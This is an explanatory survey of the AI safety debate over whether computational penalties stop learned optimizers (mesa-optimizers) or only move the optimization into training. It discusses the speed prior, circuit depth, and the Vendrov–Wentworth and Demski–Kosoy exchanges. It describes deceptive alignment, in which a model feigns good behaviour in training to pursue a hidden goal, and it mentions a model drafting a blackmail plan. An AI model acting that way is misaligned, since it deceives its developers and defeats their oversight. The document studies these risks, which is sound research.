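# Whether computational penalties displace optimization instead of preventing it

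## What a computational penalty is and what it is meant to stop

A computational penalty, or compute penalty, limits or discourages computation by a machine-learning model. It may apply to how long the model runs, how many operations it performs, how many of those must happen one after another, or how much reasoning it writes out before answering. Engineers mostly want such limits to save money and time. Some AI safety researchers have proposed them in the hope that a model with little computation available will not run its own search for ways to reach a goal, and so will not end up pursuing a goal that its developers never intended. Critics answer that the goal-directed work can happen during training instead of while the model runs, with the results stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

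### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

To train a modern AI model, developers choose an objective, which scores how well the model does on training examples, and run a procedure, usually gradient descent, that changes the model's weights in small steps to improve the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this procedure the base optimizer and its objective the base objective.

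Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search through possible tools was done by its human designer. Networks that classify images generally don't search either. But training could produce a network that contains a planning algorithm, which predicts the results of several plans and picks the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search a mesa-objective.

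Training selects the mesa-objective without anyone writing it. It keeps whatever internal objective happened to produce good scores, and more than one may do so. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that aims for red things will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with a goal different from the intended one behaves well in training because that helps it keep or pursue its goal.

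Searching takes computation, and so does planning a deception. Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), therefore suggests changing the training process to favour programs that compute less. Hubinger and colleagues had already conjectured, in what they called speculation, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

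### Search, control and stored answers

The 2019 definition is deliberately narrow, and much of the later dispute is about what it leaves out. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to it, distinguishes two meanings of the loose word "optimizer". A selection process, or search, generates options, evaluates them and keeps the best, so only the final choice matters. A controller gets a single path through the world, and every step along it counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which turns sensor readings into steering and cannot fly the route again if it goes badly. A thermostat is a simpler controller that pushes the temperature towards a target without comparing any candidates. Even if the missile keeps a simple model of where its target is, it has no goal in the 2019 sense as long as it calculates its course from a formula. A chess program is both a controller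 and a selection process, since it must play a single game well, move by move, and uses an internal search to do so.

Demski presents these as two clusters of cases and offers no formal definition. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of the point in a footnote. They fear a system that steers coherently towards an unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to expect such coherence, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

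A program can also do its searching in advance. Take a program that directs drivers around a town with 1,000 junctions. One version holds a map and, for each request, searches outward from the driver's position and compares routes to find the shortest, which can mean examining all 1,000 junctions. Another version holds a table that gives the next turn for every pair of current junction and destination, 999,000 entries in all. At run time it looks up one entry per junction and compares nothing, but its makers had to run the search for every destination beforehand to fill in the table. This is amortized computation, which is work done once, in training or earlier, to produce a direct mapping from situation to action that the program can use without repeating the work at run time.

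The map search and the table send drivers down the same roads, and either one gives a correct instruction at the next junction to a driver who misses a turn. The table therefore steers towards the destination, much as a thermostat steers towards a temperature. But it takes up far more memory than the map. And when a road closes, someone can delete it from the map and the search will go around it, whereas the table keeps directing drivers onto the closed road until someone recomputes it.

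It would help to be able to say how much optimizing each version does. The usual unit is the bit, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the outcome achieved, and compare that count with the total:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

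Optimization can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the space of outcomes that remains. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small example in which getting the second-best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, because only two of the eight are at least that good. Hubinger and colleagues use this measure to argue that a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them by selecting a finely tuned model, or the model can supply them by selecting its actions as it runs.

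The measure does little to distinguish the two route-finders, because they score the same when judged by the roads they take. Yudkowsky notes something similar about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers only had to optimize once, while the machine itself had to optimize afresh in every game. It can also be unclear what to count. A search has an explicit list of options, but a controller takes one path, so an observer has to decide what else it could have done and how an unoptimized controller would behave. Demski calls the result very subjective. Any estimate of how many bits a penalty has removed from a model depends on such a choice of baseline.

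### What a penalty can charge for

In this literature, "less computation" refers to at least five different quantities. Ordinary training minimizes almost none of them, though it does cap nearly all.

| Quantity | What it counts | What ordinary training does |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Steps before the program stops, either on average or at most | Caps it: a standard network performs the same operations on each pass, whatever its weights |
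| Circuit size | All the gates (simple operations) in the computation | Caps it through the size of network that developers choose |
| Circuit depth | The longest chain of gates in which each needs the result of the one before | Caps it through the architecture |
| Layer budget | The layers that a signal crosses in one pass through the network | Fixes it before training begins |
| Written reasoning | Tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model writes before its answer | Caps it with a length limit; minimizes it only where developers add a length penalty |

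A cap on computation, unlike a penalty, gives a model no reason to use less than the cap allows. Training doesn't reward the model for leaving a layer idle, so a model that needs only half its layers for an easy input may use the rest for anything that doesn't hurt performance. According to the literature review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, Colognese made a similar point about running time. A limit on the maximum leaves plenty of slack on inputs that need less, whereas a penalty on the average discourages extra running time on every input. To turn the caps in the table into penalties, developers would have to add a term to the training objective. The review suggests penalizing the total size of a network that can grow, the average number of activations in a pass, or an estimate of the network's depth.

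A network's size and depth are easy to confuse, but widening a network can increase its size much more than its depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each gate can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds. The first hidden layer contributes a depth of 2 (multiply, then apply the activation function), the second contributes 4 (multiply, two rounds of adding, activation) and the output contributes 3, for a total of 9. The network has 47 gates. Widening the hidden layers from four neurons to eight more than triples the number of gates, to 159, but increases the depth only to 11.

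In the extreme case, a limit on depth alone constrains hardly anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a circuit of depth *n* can compute any function of *n* inputs if it is a giant lookup table with the right output for every possible input, though the size of that circuit grows exponentially with *n*. (The table of next turns is a smaller example of such a lookup table.) Their definition of a network's depth therefore admits only circuits of reasonable size.

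For real models the numbers are larger but follow the same pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put upper bounds on the depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models of 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count depth slightly differently in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They find that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure. They do not know the figures for closed models, but cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

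Developers have found additional serial computation in written reasoning. A language model produces one token per pass and then reads its own text back in, so each token of its chain of thought (the working it writes before an answer) adds another pass through all the layers. A layer budget therefore limits what a model can do between one token and the next, and a penalty on tokens limits how many passes it makes. Looped transformers and latent-reasoning models get around the layer budget. A looped transformer sends the signal through the same layers several times, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal states back in without turning them into text. For these models, Sheffield and colleagues multiply depth by the number of loops or reasoning steps.

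### The speed prior

The best-known formal compute penalty, the speed prior, came from the theory of prediction and is older than the worry about mesa-optimizers. A prior is the weight a predictor gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. In Ray Solomonoff's theory, which dates from the 1960s, the hypotheses are programs, and a program of *L* bits gets weight 2^(−*L*), so each additional bit halves its weight. This weighting ignores how long a program runs, and no computer can calculate it exactly. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a computable alternative in *The Speed Prior*. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes it as a measure based on the fastest way of describing something, whereas Solomonoff's is based on the shortest.

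Alignment researchers usually have this version in mind, for a program of *L* bits that runs for *t* steps:

weight ∝ 2^(−(*L* + log₂ *t*)) = 2^(−*L*) ÷ *t*

Demski's *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* describes a penalty that treats doubling a program's running time as equivalent to making the program one bit longer. This penalty is mild. A program that takes a million times as long as another receives an extra penalty of about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of plain text. A term in the training objective proportional to running time would be far harsher.

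Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced the formula above as a variant of Schmidhuber's prior and showed that his original equals 2^(−2*L*) ÷ *t*, up to a constant factor. Doubling the time still halves the weight, but one more bit of length now quarters it. This is because Schmidhuber defined the prior by a procedure that draws each bit of the program with a coin toss and also halves the program's time allowance whenever the program reads a new bit.

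The discrepancy matters for the choice between searching for an answer and storing it. Suppose a problem's solution is one of about a million candidates (2^20). A program can store the solution, which adds 20 bits to its length, or try the candidates one by one, which takes about 2^20 steps. If we ignore the length of the search routine, the variant gives both programs the same weight, and this is the trade that Demski describes. Schmidhuber's original, which gave the idea its name, gives the searching program about a million times more weight than the storing one, so on this rough count it does not discourage search in favour of stored answers at all.

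Nobody could train a neural network on either formula directly. Filan and colleagues show that computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in general and give a doubly exponential upper bound for their variant. They also show that neither can be computed in polynomial time. Alignment writers mostly use the name for the general idea. Colognese, for example, says that any training process that favours programs with less computation has a "speed prior/bias". The 2022 review applies the term to average running time, maximum running time, circuit size and circuit depth. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more careful and gives the circuit-size and circuit-depth versions their own names. An argument about one of these quantities may well fail for another. For instance, the number of gates is partly a measure of description length, so a penalty on circuit size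 also favours programs that are simple to write down, which a penalty on depth does not necessarily do.

Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to discourage search at run time, so that the base optimizer would precompute useful heuristics itself and delegate less to the model. In the town with 1,000 junctions, that means replacing the map with the table. Someone who inspected the program afterwards would find no search in it, but drivers would still reach the same destinations. This leaves open whether the penalty has removed the optimization or only moved it.

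## The view that penalties leave less optimization in the model

People who favour compute penalties can accept that training will precompute a good deal. They claim that the finished model will do less searching of its own, which makes it less likely to pursue a wrong goal competently. They start by asking why training would produce a model that searches at all.

### The time-penalty hypothesis

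One reason is that search is compact. Hubinger and colleagues point out that tic-tac-toe doesn't need search, because simple rules give perfect play. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, but a model can play well from all of them with a single strategy of looking ahead through a tree of possible moves, guided by learned rules of thumb. Storing that strategy takes much less information than storing a good move for every position.

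The same can hold even when the training environment never varies. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a model on a single long, complicated maze. A list of every turn has a long description, while a general algorithm for solving mazes has a fairly short one. If the base optimizer favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a model that can solve any maze.

The list of turns, however, runs faster than the general algorithm, which has to explore dead ends. A penalty on the model's running time therefore counts against delegating work to a mesa-optimizer. So Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length will favour mesa-optimizers and that penalizing running time will disfavour them.

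This reasoning underlies Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. (A Boolean circuit is made of gates that work on true-or-false values.) They offer no proof, and cite earlier work by Paul Christiano on minimal circuits. The conjecture has an intuitive rationale, at least for circuit size. A program can repeat a loop a million times with one short instruction, but a circuit has no loops and needs separate gates for each repetition. Search therefore loses most of its advantage in compactness, and whether it takes fewer gates than storing the answers depends on how much computation it needs. That makes the conjecture plausible for many problems, but it covers every problem, so a single one whose smallest circuit contains a search would refute it.

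### Search under a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov (2022) argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that training gives search little advantage even without a penalty.

Vendrov starts by asking what "compact" means. The usual measure, description length, ignores running time, so a program that finishes in a millisecond and one that runs until the heat death of the universe can be equally short. Human programmers also like short programs, because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. The shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually some kind of explicit search with a simple objective. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort is very easy to write, but ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them takes millions of shuffles on average. A routine that inserts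 each item in its proper place is slightly longer and needs at most 45 comparisons.

Deep learning looks for programs differently. In Vendrov's illustration, training adjusts the parameters of a computation to find the best approximate answer within at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search inside the model uses operations and memory that could have gone into a better direct policy. These limits allow five billion multiply-adds in total. If evaluating one candidate plan well took 500 million, the model could evaluate ten plans but would have no operations left to generate them.

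Vendrov concludes that training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead. He acknowledges that we don't really know what kinds of programs gradient descent selects for in realistic environments.

If a fixed compute budget already discourages search, a penalty on running time should discourage it more, provided the model has plenty of room to store heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues note that limiting a model's size pushes training to get as much performance as it can from the available capacity, which favours compressed policies. A developer who reduced computation by shrinking the network would also leave less room for heuristics, and could end up encouraging search. The argument works best for a penalty that makes a model faster while leaving it large.

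A more formal argument for part of this view comes from Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They consider tasks where a checker can verify any proposed answer, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. With unlimited time, a system needs to learn nothing in order to do such tasks perfectly, since it can try every possible answer until one passes. Achille and Soatto build on an older result of Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff about a universal solver, which can tackle any task of this kind:

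time taken by the universal solver ≤ 2^ℓ × time taken by the best specialized program

Here ℓ is the length of the specialized program in bits. Even a 20-bit program gives a factor of about a million. Training helps because past experience lets the solver write useful programs in fewer bits, for example by reusing parts of earlier solutions. Shortening the program by 10 bits makes the factor about a thousand times smaller.

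Achille and Soatto show that any system that optimizes its time must learn a minimum amount from past data, equal to the logarithm of the speed-up. They describe this learning as amortizing the computation that would otherwise happen at run time. This supports the expectation that a penalty on time moves work into training. It gives less support to the idea that search disappears, because a well-trained universal solver still tries programs, only in a much better order. Achille and Soatto want developers to account for time because they think it leads to more intelligent systems, and they do not argue that it leads to safer ones.

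### Vendrov's exceptions

The most important of several limits Vendrov places on the argument is that it applies only to programs that compare candidates. Gradient descent could still select for a controller, or a hierarchy of controllers, and such a model might represent the outcome it steers towards, as a thermostat does. A model could therefore be goal-directed without doing any search.

Some tasks also have no good alternative to search. Randomly generated mazes have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so a model loses little by searching. A mild preference for simple programs could then be enough to make training favor search, and Vendrov expects that training would produce an inner search.

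Evolution is the standard example of an optimizer that produced other optimizers, namely humans. Vendrov thinks it is a poor guide to deep learning because evolution had to specify the brain through the genome, a narrow channel that favors short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues make the same observation and call the channel an information funnel. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each weight directly, but future training methods might have one. Vendrov mentions training spread over a huge number of computers with limited bandwidth between them.

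A commenter on Vendrov's post objected that search seems central to what humans can do. Vendrov replied that humans owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge, than to individual skill at searching. He offered AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of how far a system might get without search, because he thought it very likely did not evaluate many possibilities before acting. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, considers tens of thousands of positions before each move. The AlphaStar example is suggestive, but Vendrov was guessing at the program's internal workings. The commenter answered that search matters even if culture does too, since people can build steam engines without first being bred for it over generations.

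### Why less search might be safer

If a model can steer towards a goal without searching, reducing search is worthwhile only if search is the more dangerous way to do it. The best reason to think it is comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who point out that a mesa-optimizer can optimize its actions immediately in a situation it has never met, while stored behaviour stays the same until further training changes it. For example, if the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors does so by searching, it will find red objects in completely new mazes, but if it has only memorized turns, it will get lost. Its developers wanted neither result, but only the searching agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

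Vendrov has a similar intuition. At a given level of capability, he expects search to be more brittle than control and more likely to generalize catastrophically, though he says this is unclear and that both could be lethal at the limit of capability. The memorized turns are also an easy case. A good controller can handle many situations that weren't in its training, and the better it handles them, the less protection its lack of search provides.

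### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth published the main reply, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), within days. He argued that people who consider search inefficient are thinking of a crude kind, which he calls "babble and prune", that generates complete candidate plans, throws out the bad ones and repeats.

People rarely plan by listing complete plans and comparing them. Wentworth's example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a dozen stores to choose from and a full calendar will look for a free slot first, because time is the tight constraint, and then pick a store close to where they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they also need a slot that ends with going home. Each constraint rules out many plans at once.

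Standard algorithms use similar shortcuts. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the A* algorithm works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and uses a heuristic to decide which of them to extend, instead of generating and comparing complete routes. Wentworth stresses that a program can generate such heuristics by a general method, which is to drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. For example, if a maze had no walls, the solution would be a straight line to the exit. The program can use the length of that line to decide which directions to explore first in the real maze.

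Heuristics of this kind tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for most road trips, whatever the destination, and a busy person should check the calendar first whether planning a holiday or a meeting. One set of heuristics can therefore serve many goals. A planner that accepts any goal can also call itself to solve subproblems and store the solutions to those that recur. Wentworth concludes that training should favour a reusable planner because it is both efficient and compact. Thane Ruthenis added in a comment that the world also favours such planners, since agents often face problems whose answers they could not have memorized. Wentworth agreed that his argument had left this out.

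Vendrov wrote that the reply had moved him substantially towards expecting inner algorithms like A*, despite the computation they require, and he added it to the caveats in his own post. But he thought the usefulness of solving subproblems recursively would favour search only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not in transformers, the usual design for language models then and now. He also continued to reject the argument from compactness.

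They disagree about whether gradient descent favors compact policies. Wentworth reasons that if a policy needs few parameters, the remaining parameters can vary freely, so the policy takes up more of the space of possible settings and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov thinks that training with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, selects for a low sum of squared weights, and that this is different from a short description. He argued that if compact policies dominated, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, should be compressible into a model with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, but in practice performance fell sharply after about a factor of two. Open models a fraction of GPT-3's size now outperform it, which weakens that evidence, although better data and longer training account for some of the improvement. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had mathematical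 hints that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said that this would be a crux for him if true.

The two also mean different things by "search". Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. He counts A* as search but not a formula that computes the best answer directly, and he calls human problem-solving "not very search-like" because people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" for anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. *Searching for Search*, from later in 2022, says that we don't know what search is, because the space of search algorithms seems much larger than the usual examples suggest.

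Some researchers who doubt that models will contain a general-purpose planner accept that models may do some searching, but they think heuristics will provide most of the optimization. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then the quality of the result depends heavily on which plans it compares. Singling out one plan from 10^100 takes about 332 bits of optimization. Choosing the best of a million contributes about 20, so whatever proposes the million plans has to supply the other 312.

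Wentworth's reply seriously weakens the claim that an efficient model will contain no search, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a tighter compute budget reduces the number of candidates a model can consider. However, if the danger lies in a planner that can work towards any goal, considering fewer candidates may not reduce that danger much, because good heuristics let such a planner succeed with only a few.

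### Reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released the first of its o-series models, which it had trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Some participants in the debate saw this as ironic for the argument from efficiency. Developers who were supposed to be selecting hard for computational efficiency were now using much more computation at run time and, by these participants' account, using it for something close to babble and prune.

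The objection does show that developers will pay for run-time computation when it improves the answers enough, so we can't count on their wish to save money alone to keep models from searching. They will also be reluctant to adopt a penalty that reduces performance. But time and computation cost money, which gives developers a commercial reason to limit them too. Achille and Soatto argue that a system should balance accuracy against time, and that the right balance depends on the task and the user.

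This objection to the time-penalty hypothesis fails because the hypothesis is about what happens when developers penalize computation, and here they rewarded it. The hypothesis would lead one to expect models to search more when training rewards longer reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimization, because it gives a model more time to finish its computations. A chain of thought provides this ability. It also undermines Vendrov's reason for setting recursion aside, because a transformer that reads back its own text can return to a subproblem as often as necessary. His argument about fixed budgets now applies mainly to the computation between one token and the next. Developers set the budget for the whole system by limiting the number of tokens or penalizing their use.

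Sceptics of inner search also replied that they had never denied the benefits of thinking for longer. They doubted that a model would contain an explicitly represented goal that someone could find and replace, and better results from longer chains of thought do not settle whether it does.

Longer reasoning might even help with safety in some cases. In *Leveraging Introspection for Alignment*, Yotam Schachter (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suspects that current models misbehave more because of "'subconscious' drives and heuristics" than because of anything they actively optimize for. Schachter suggests adding notes about a model's internal state to its chain of thought, for instance that it was "feeling desperate" when it wrote a plan for blackmail, so that it can reconsider. The idea is untested, and Schachter's case for it starts from a belief, held on "loose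 evidence and a lot of vibes", that Anthropic's language model Claude in a functional sense "wants" to be aligned. But if Greenblatt is right, a penalty on run-time computation would leave the source of the misbehaviour in place and give the model less opportunity to correct it.

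## The view that penalties only move the optimization

Critics of compute penalties agree that penalizing computation will probably make a model search less. They doubt that this makes the model safer, because training can give a model the results of a search without making the model search. Demski stated this objection most directly, in a comment about whether the smallest circuit for a task could be dangerous. Demski had assumed that such a circuit would never search, and would instead do something closer to memorizing what a search had found, with some abstractions to save space. But Demski argued that the circuit could still follow the same policy as an agent that searches, which would be "exactly as concerning".

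Another of Demski's comments applies this to compute penalties in general. The missile from *Selection vs Control* calculates its course from a formula and uses very little processing power for planning, so a method that eliminated programs for computing too much would not eliminate it. Someone in the same discussion doubted that formulas would be enough for a missile with the much harder problem of choosing its own target and dodging countermeasures, and would have been "somewhat surprised" if the best policy for it involved no search.

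### Where the work can go

A simple game shows how a program that doesn't search can play as well as one that does. Two players start with 21 matches and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program can choose its first move by playing out all 223,317 possible games. A compute penalty would discourage that, but the program's makers have other methods that take less computation.

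They can run the search in advance and store the results in a table with one entry for each pile size, 21 in all. Given a pile of 19, for example, the finished program looks up the entry and takes three.

They can also compress the work into a rule that gives the answer directly. The rule here is to divide the number of matches by four and take as many matches as the remainder, which leaves the opponent with a multiple of four. After each of the opponent's moves, the program takes enough to bring the round's total to four, so it gets the last match. When the remainder is zero, the program loses against good play whatever it takes. Demski's own example of such a strategy is calculus, which can find the top of a curve by solving an equation instead of trying points along it.

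A program can also split the work among several rules. Suppose that under one rule, it takes one match if the pile has an odd number of matches. Under another, it takes two if the number of complete pairs in the pile is odd. With seven matches, both rules apply, so the program takes three and leaves four. The total it takes always equals the remainder when the pile is divided by four, but neither rule mentions multiples of four or winning, and neither is a good strategy alone.

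A commenter on Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* thought that a model's single central value could similarly turn into "a cloud of interlocking heuristics" that carries out essentially the same logic. The commenter said people often do this when they want the benefits of acting on a value without others seeing that they hold it.

### Demski's continuum

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that there is no obvious place to draw a line between search and its substitutes, and lists six kinds of strategy ranging from one to the other. The match game has a version of each.

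| Kind of strategy | How it finds an answer | In the match game |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Tries a large space of possibilities | Play out all 223,317 games |
| Heuristic search | Mixes brute force with faster, smarter steps | Look a few moves ahead and judge the rest by rules of thumb |
| Efficient iteration, such as binary search or Newton's method | Exploits the structure of the problem, but still steps through possibilities | Work upwards from an empty pile, marking each size as won or lost |
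| Knowledge-based calculation, such as calculus | Computes the solution with no iteration | Take the remainder after dividing by four |
| Decision tree | Does a little computation that still captures some structure | Ask whether the pile is odd, then whether the number of pairs is odd |
| Lookup table | Retrieves a stored answer | Read one of 21 entries |

Demski proposes including all of these programs, whether or not they search. Demski argues that a program that searches and one that doesn't are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. If the programs that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem.

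Vendrov, who thinks training gives search little advantage, also sees a continuum. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov wrote that "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control", since it never considers a bad action. Vendrov wouldn't call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent before acting, because nearly all of the optimization would come from whatever set its starting point. Measuring only those five steps would miss most of the optimization.

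Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the broad definition seems to cover any highly competent policy. Demski partly agreed and suggested excluding systems that are totally myopic, such as one that answers each question with no regard for what happens afterwards. Even if its answers are bad, such a system does not steer the world in any particular direction. Demski had no settled definition of "totally myopic", but without some such exclusion, any model that performs well under a compute penalty would count as evidence for the displacement objection, including one that only recognizes cats.

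### Kosoy's counterexample

Demski's remark about minimal circuits came out of an older question. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. Christiano suspected that it could not, because if a daemon has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict.

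Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample in which a player faces the same opponent in a series of games and trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. If the opponent is an agent, the smallest accurate circuit may have to contain a copy of it. This alone proves little, because the player trained the circuit to model an adversary.

Kosoy adds that the player will later use the circuit on a different set of games, and that the opponent knows this. During the training games, the opponent imitates another agent, which looks for strategies whose best reply is as easy as possible to exploit. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games now contains this imitated agent. The player makes the best reply to its predicted moves and wins throughout training. When the games change, the player still relies on the imitated agent, which has in effect chosen the player's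 replies to be exploitable, and the real opponent exploits them.

In a crude version of the counterexample, a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock throughout training, the player learns to answer with paper, and the opponent then switches to scissors. But a circuit can predict rock every time without containing any agent, so the counterexample requires games varied enough that working out the moves takes a smaller circuit than storing them, and it also requires a task that involves an agent. Another commenter pointed out that allowing such tasks makes the answer to Christiano's question trivial, because the smallest circuit that can run any program it receives as input will run an agent whenever the input describes one. Tasks that involve agents are common, though, since language models train largely by predicting what people wrote.

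### When a small circuit would search

Demski at first classed Kosoy's example as a circuit that steers without searching. Kosoy replied that a circuit simulating a searching agent is also searching. She argued that a circuit can reproduce *t* steps of any computation with on the order of *t*² gates, so simulating the agent this way is much more like running the search than memorizing its results.

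Demski then estimated when the smallest circuit would store a search's results instead of running the search. A table that covers every possible input of *n* bits has 2^*n* rows. If the number of steps in the search grows exponentially with *n*, running it and storing its results should require circuits of about the same size. If the search takes fewer steps, the smallest circuit will run it, and if it takes more, the smallest circuit will store the results.

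Kosoy's bound is correct but loose, and the tie depends on a tighter one. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, showed that a circuit can simulate *t* steps of a standard machine with on the order of *t* log *t* gates. For a search of 2^20 steps, about a million, on inputs of 20 bits, Kosoy's bound allows a circuit of about a trillion gates, ignoring constant factors, so a table with a million rows would look far smaller. Pippenger and Fischer's bound gives about 21 million gates, which is much closer to the table's size.

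Demski's estimate combines two separate quantities. The size of the table depends on the number of situations, while the size of a brute-force search circuit depends on the number of plans it compares. Suppose that 40 bits describe the situation, 10 bits describe a plan, and evaluating one plan takes 1,000 gates. A circuit that evaluates all 1,024 plans needs about a million gates, while a table needs over a trillion rows. If 10 bits describe the situation and 40 bits the plan, the table has only 1,024 rows, but the search has over a trillion plans to evaluate. A penalty on circuit size should therefore favour memorizing when a model encounters few situations but has many plans to choose from. The same penalty could favour search in a model that acts in the open world, because it encounters an enormous number of situations. These sizes are only upper limits, because the smallest circuit may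 use a compressed rule that is smaller than both, as the remainder rule is in the match game.

Researchers in AI planning had a similar argument in the 1980s about "universal plans", which store in advance an action for every possible situation. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that the table of stored actions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even ignoring the work of building it. Ginsberg concluded that a system that handles interesting problems has to do some of its thinking at run time. Schoppers replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) that universal plans store reactions for whole classes of situations, and that this is an ordinary trade of space for time. Schoppers defended using more space but did not want to go to either extreme.

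*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) later gave the dispute a mathematical form. It defines three standards of completeness for universal plans and shows that a plan cannot meet even the weakest if both its size and its running time must stay polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a structure in complexity theory, does not collapse, as most complexity theorists believe. The impossibility no longer holds if either limit is dropped.

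Displacement under compute penalties therefore has limits. If developers restrict both a model's time and its room for stored answers, it will have to fail at something in hard enough domains. But a penalty on time alone still lets the model store answers, and developers have been willing to build very large models. A model also scores well in training if it handles the common cases, and stored heuristics may be enough for those even where no small table could cover every case.

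### Whether stored behaviour is as dangerous as search

Demski's claim of equal danger depends on where the two programs are equally effective. If they do the same thing in every situation, the claim is true almost by definition. But a compute penalty selects between programs that do equally well in training, and these can behave very differently outside it.

If the match game changes so that players may take up to four matches, a program that searches for a way to get the last match will soon find that leaving multiples of five works. The table, the remainder rule and the pair of rules will still leave multiples of four, and a good opponent will beat them. If instead the old limit stands but whoever takes the last match loses, the stored programs will still collect the last match as skilfully as before, and so will a program that searches with that goal built in. Stored behaviour is therefore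 safer than search when the means that worked in training stop working, but it gives no protection when they still work and the result is no longer what anyone wants.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, develops the argument that stored behaviour is safer. Millidge contrasts direct optimization, which works out the best response to each new situation as it arises, with amortized optimization, which learns a mapping from situations to responses. In simplified form, for a situation *x*:

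direct: response = the *a* that maximizes score(*x*, *a*)

amortized: response = *f*(*x*), where training has chosen *f* to match good responses across a dataset

With enough computation, a direct optimizer can act in ways that have nothing in common with its past behaviour. An amortized optimizer is limited by how well its learned function generalizes, and it needs far more data. A chess program that plans needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. Millidge argues that, for the same reason, nobody can get a solution to AI alignment by asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The model estimates what its data contains, and the data contains only people's speculation about what such a textbook might say.

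Millidge concludes that amortized systems are less likely to gain capabilities suddenly from little data and are "likely much safer overall". This conclusion assumes that the training data gives little weight to unsafe actions. Millidge also expects advanced AI to mix the two kinds, just as people mostly act on autopilot but plan when something is new and important.

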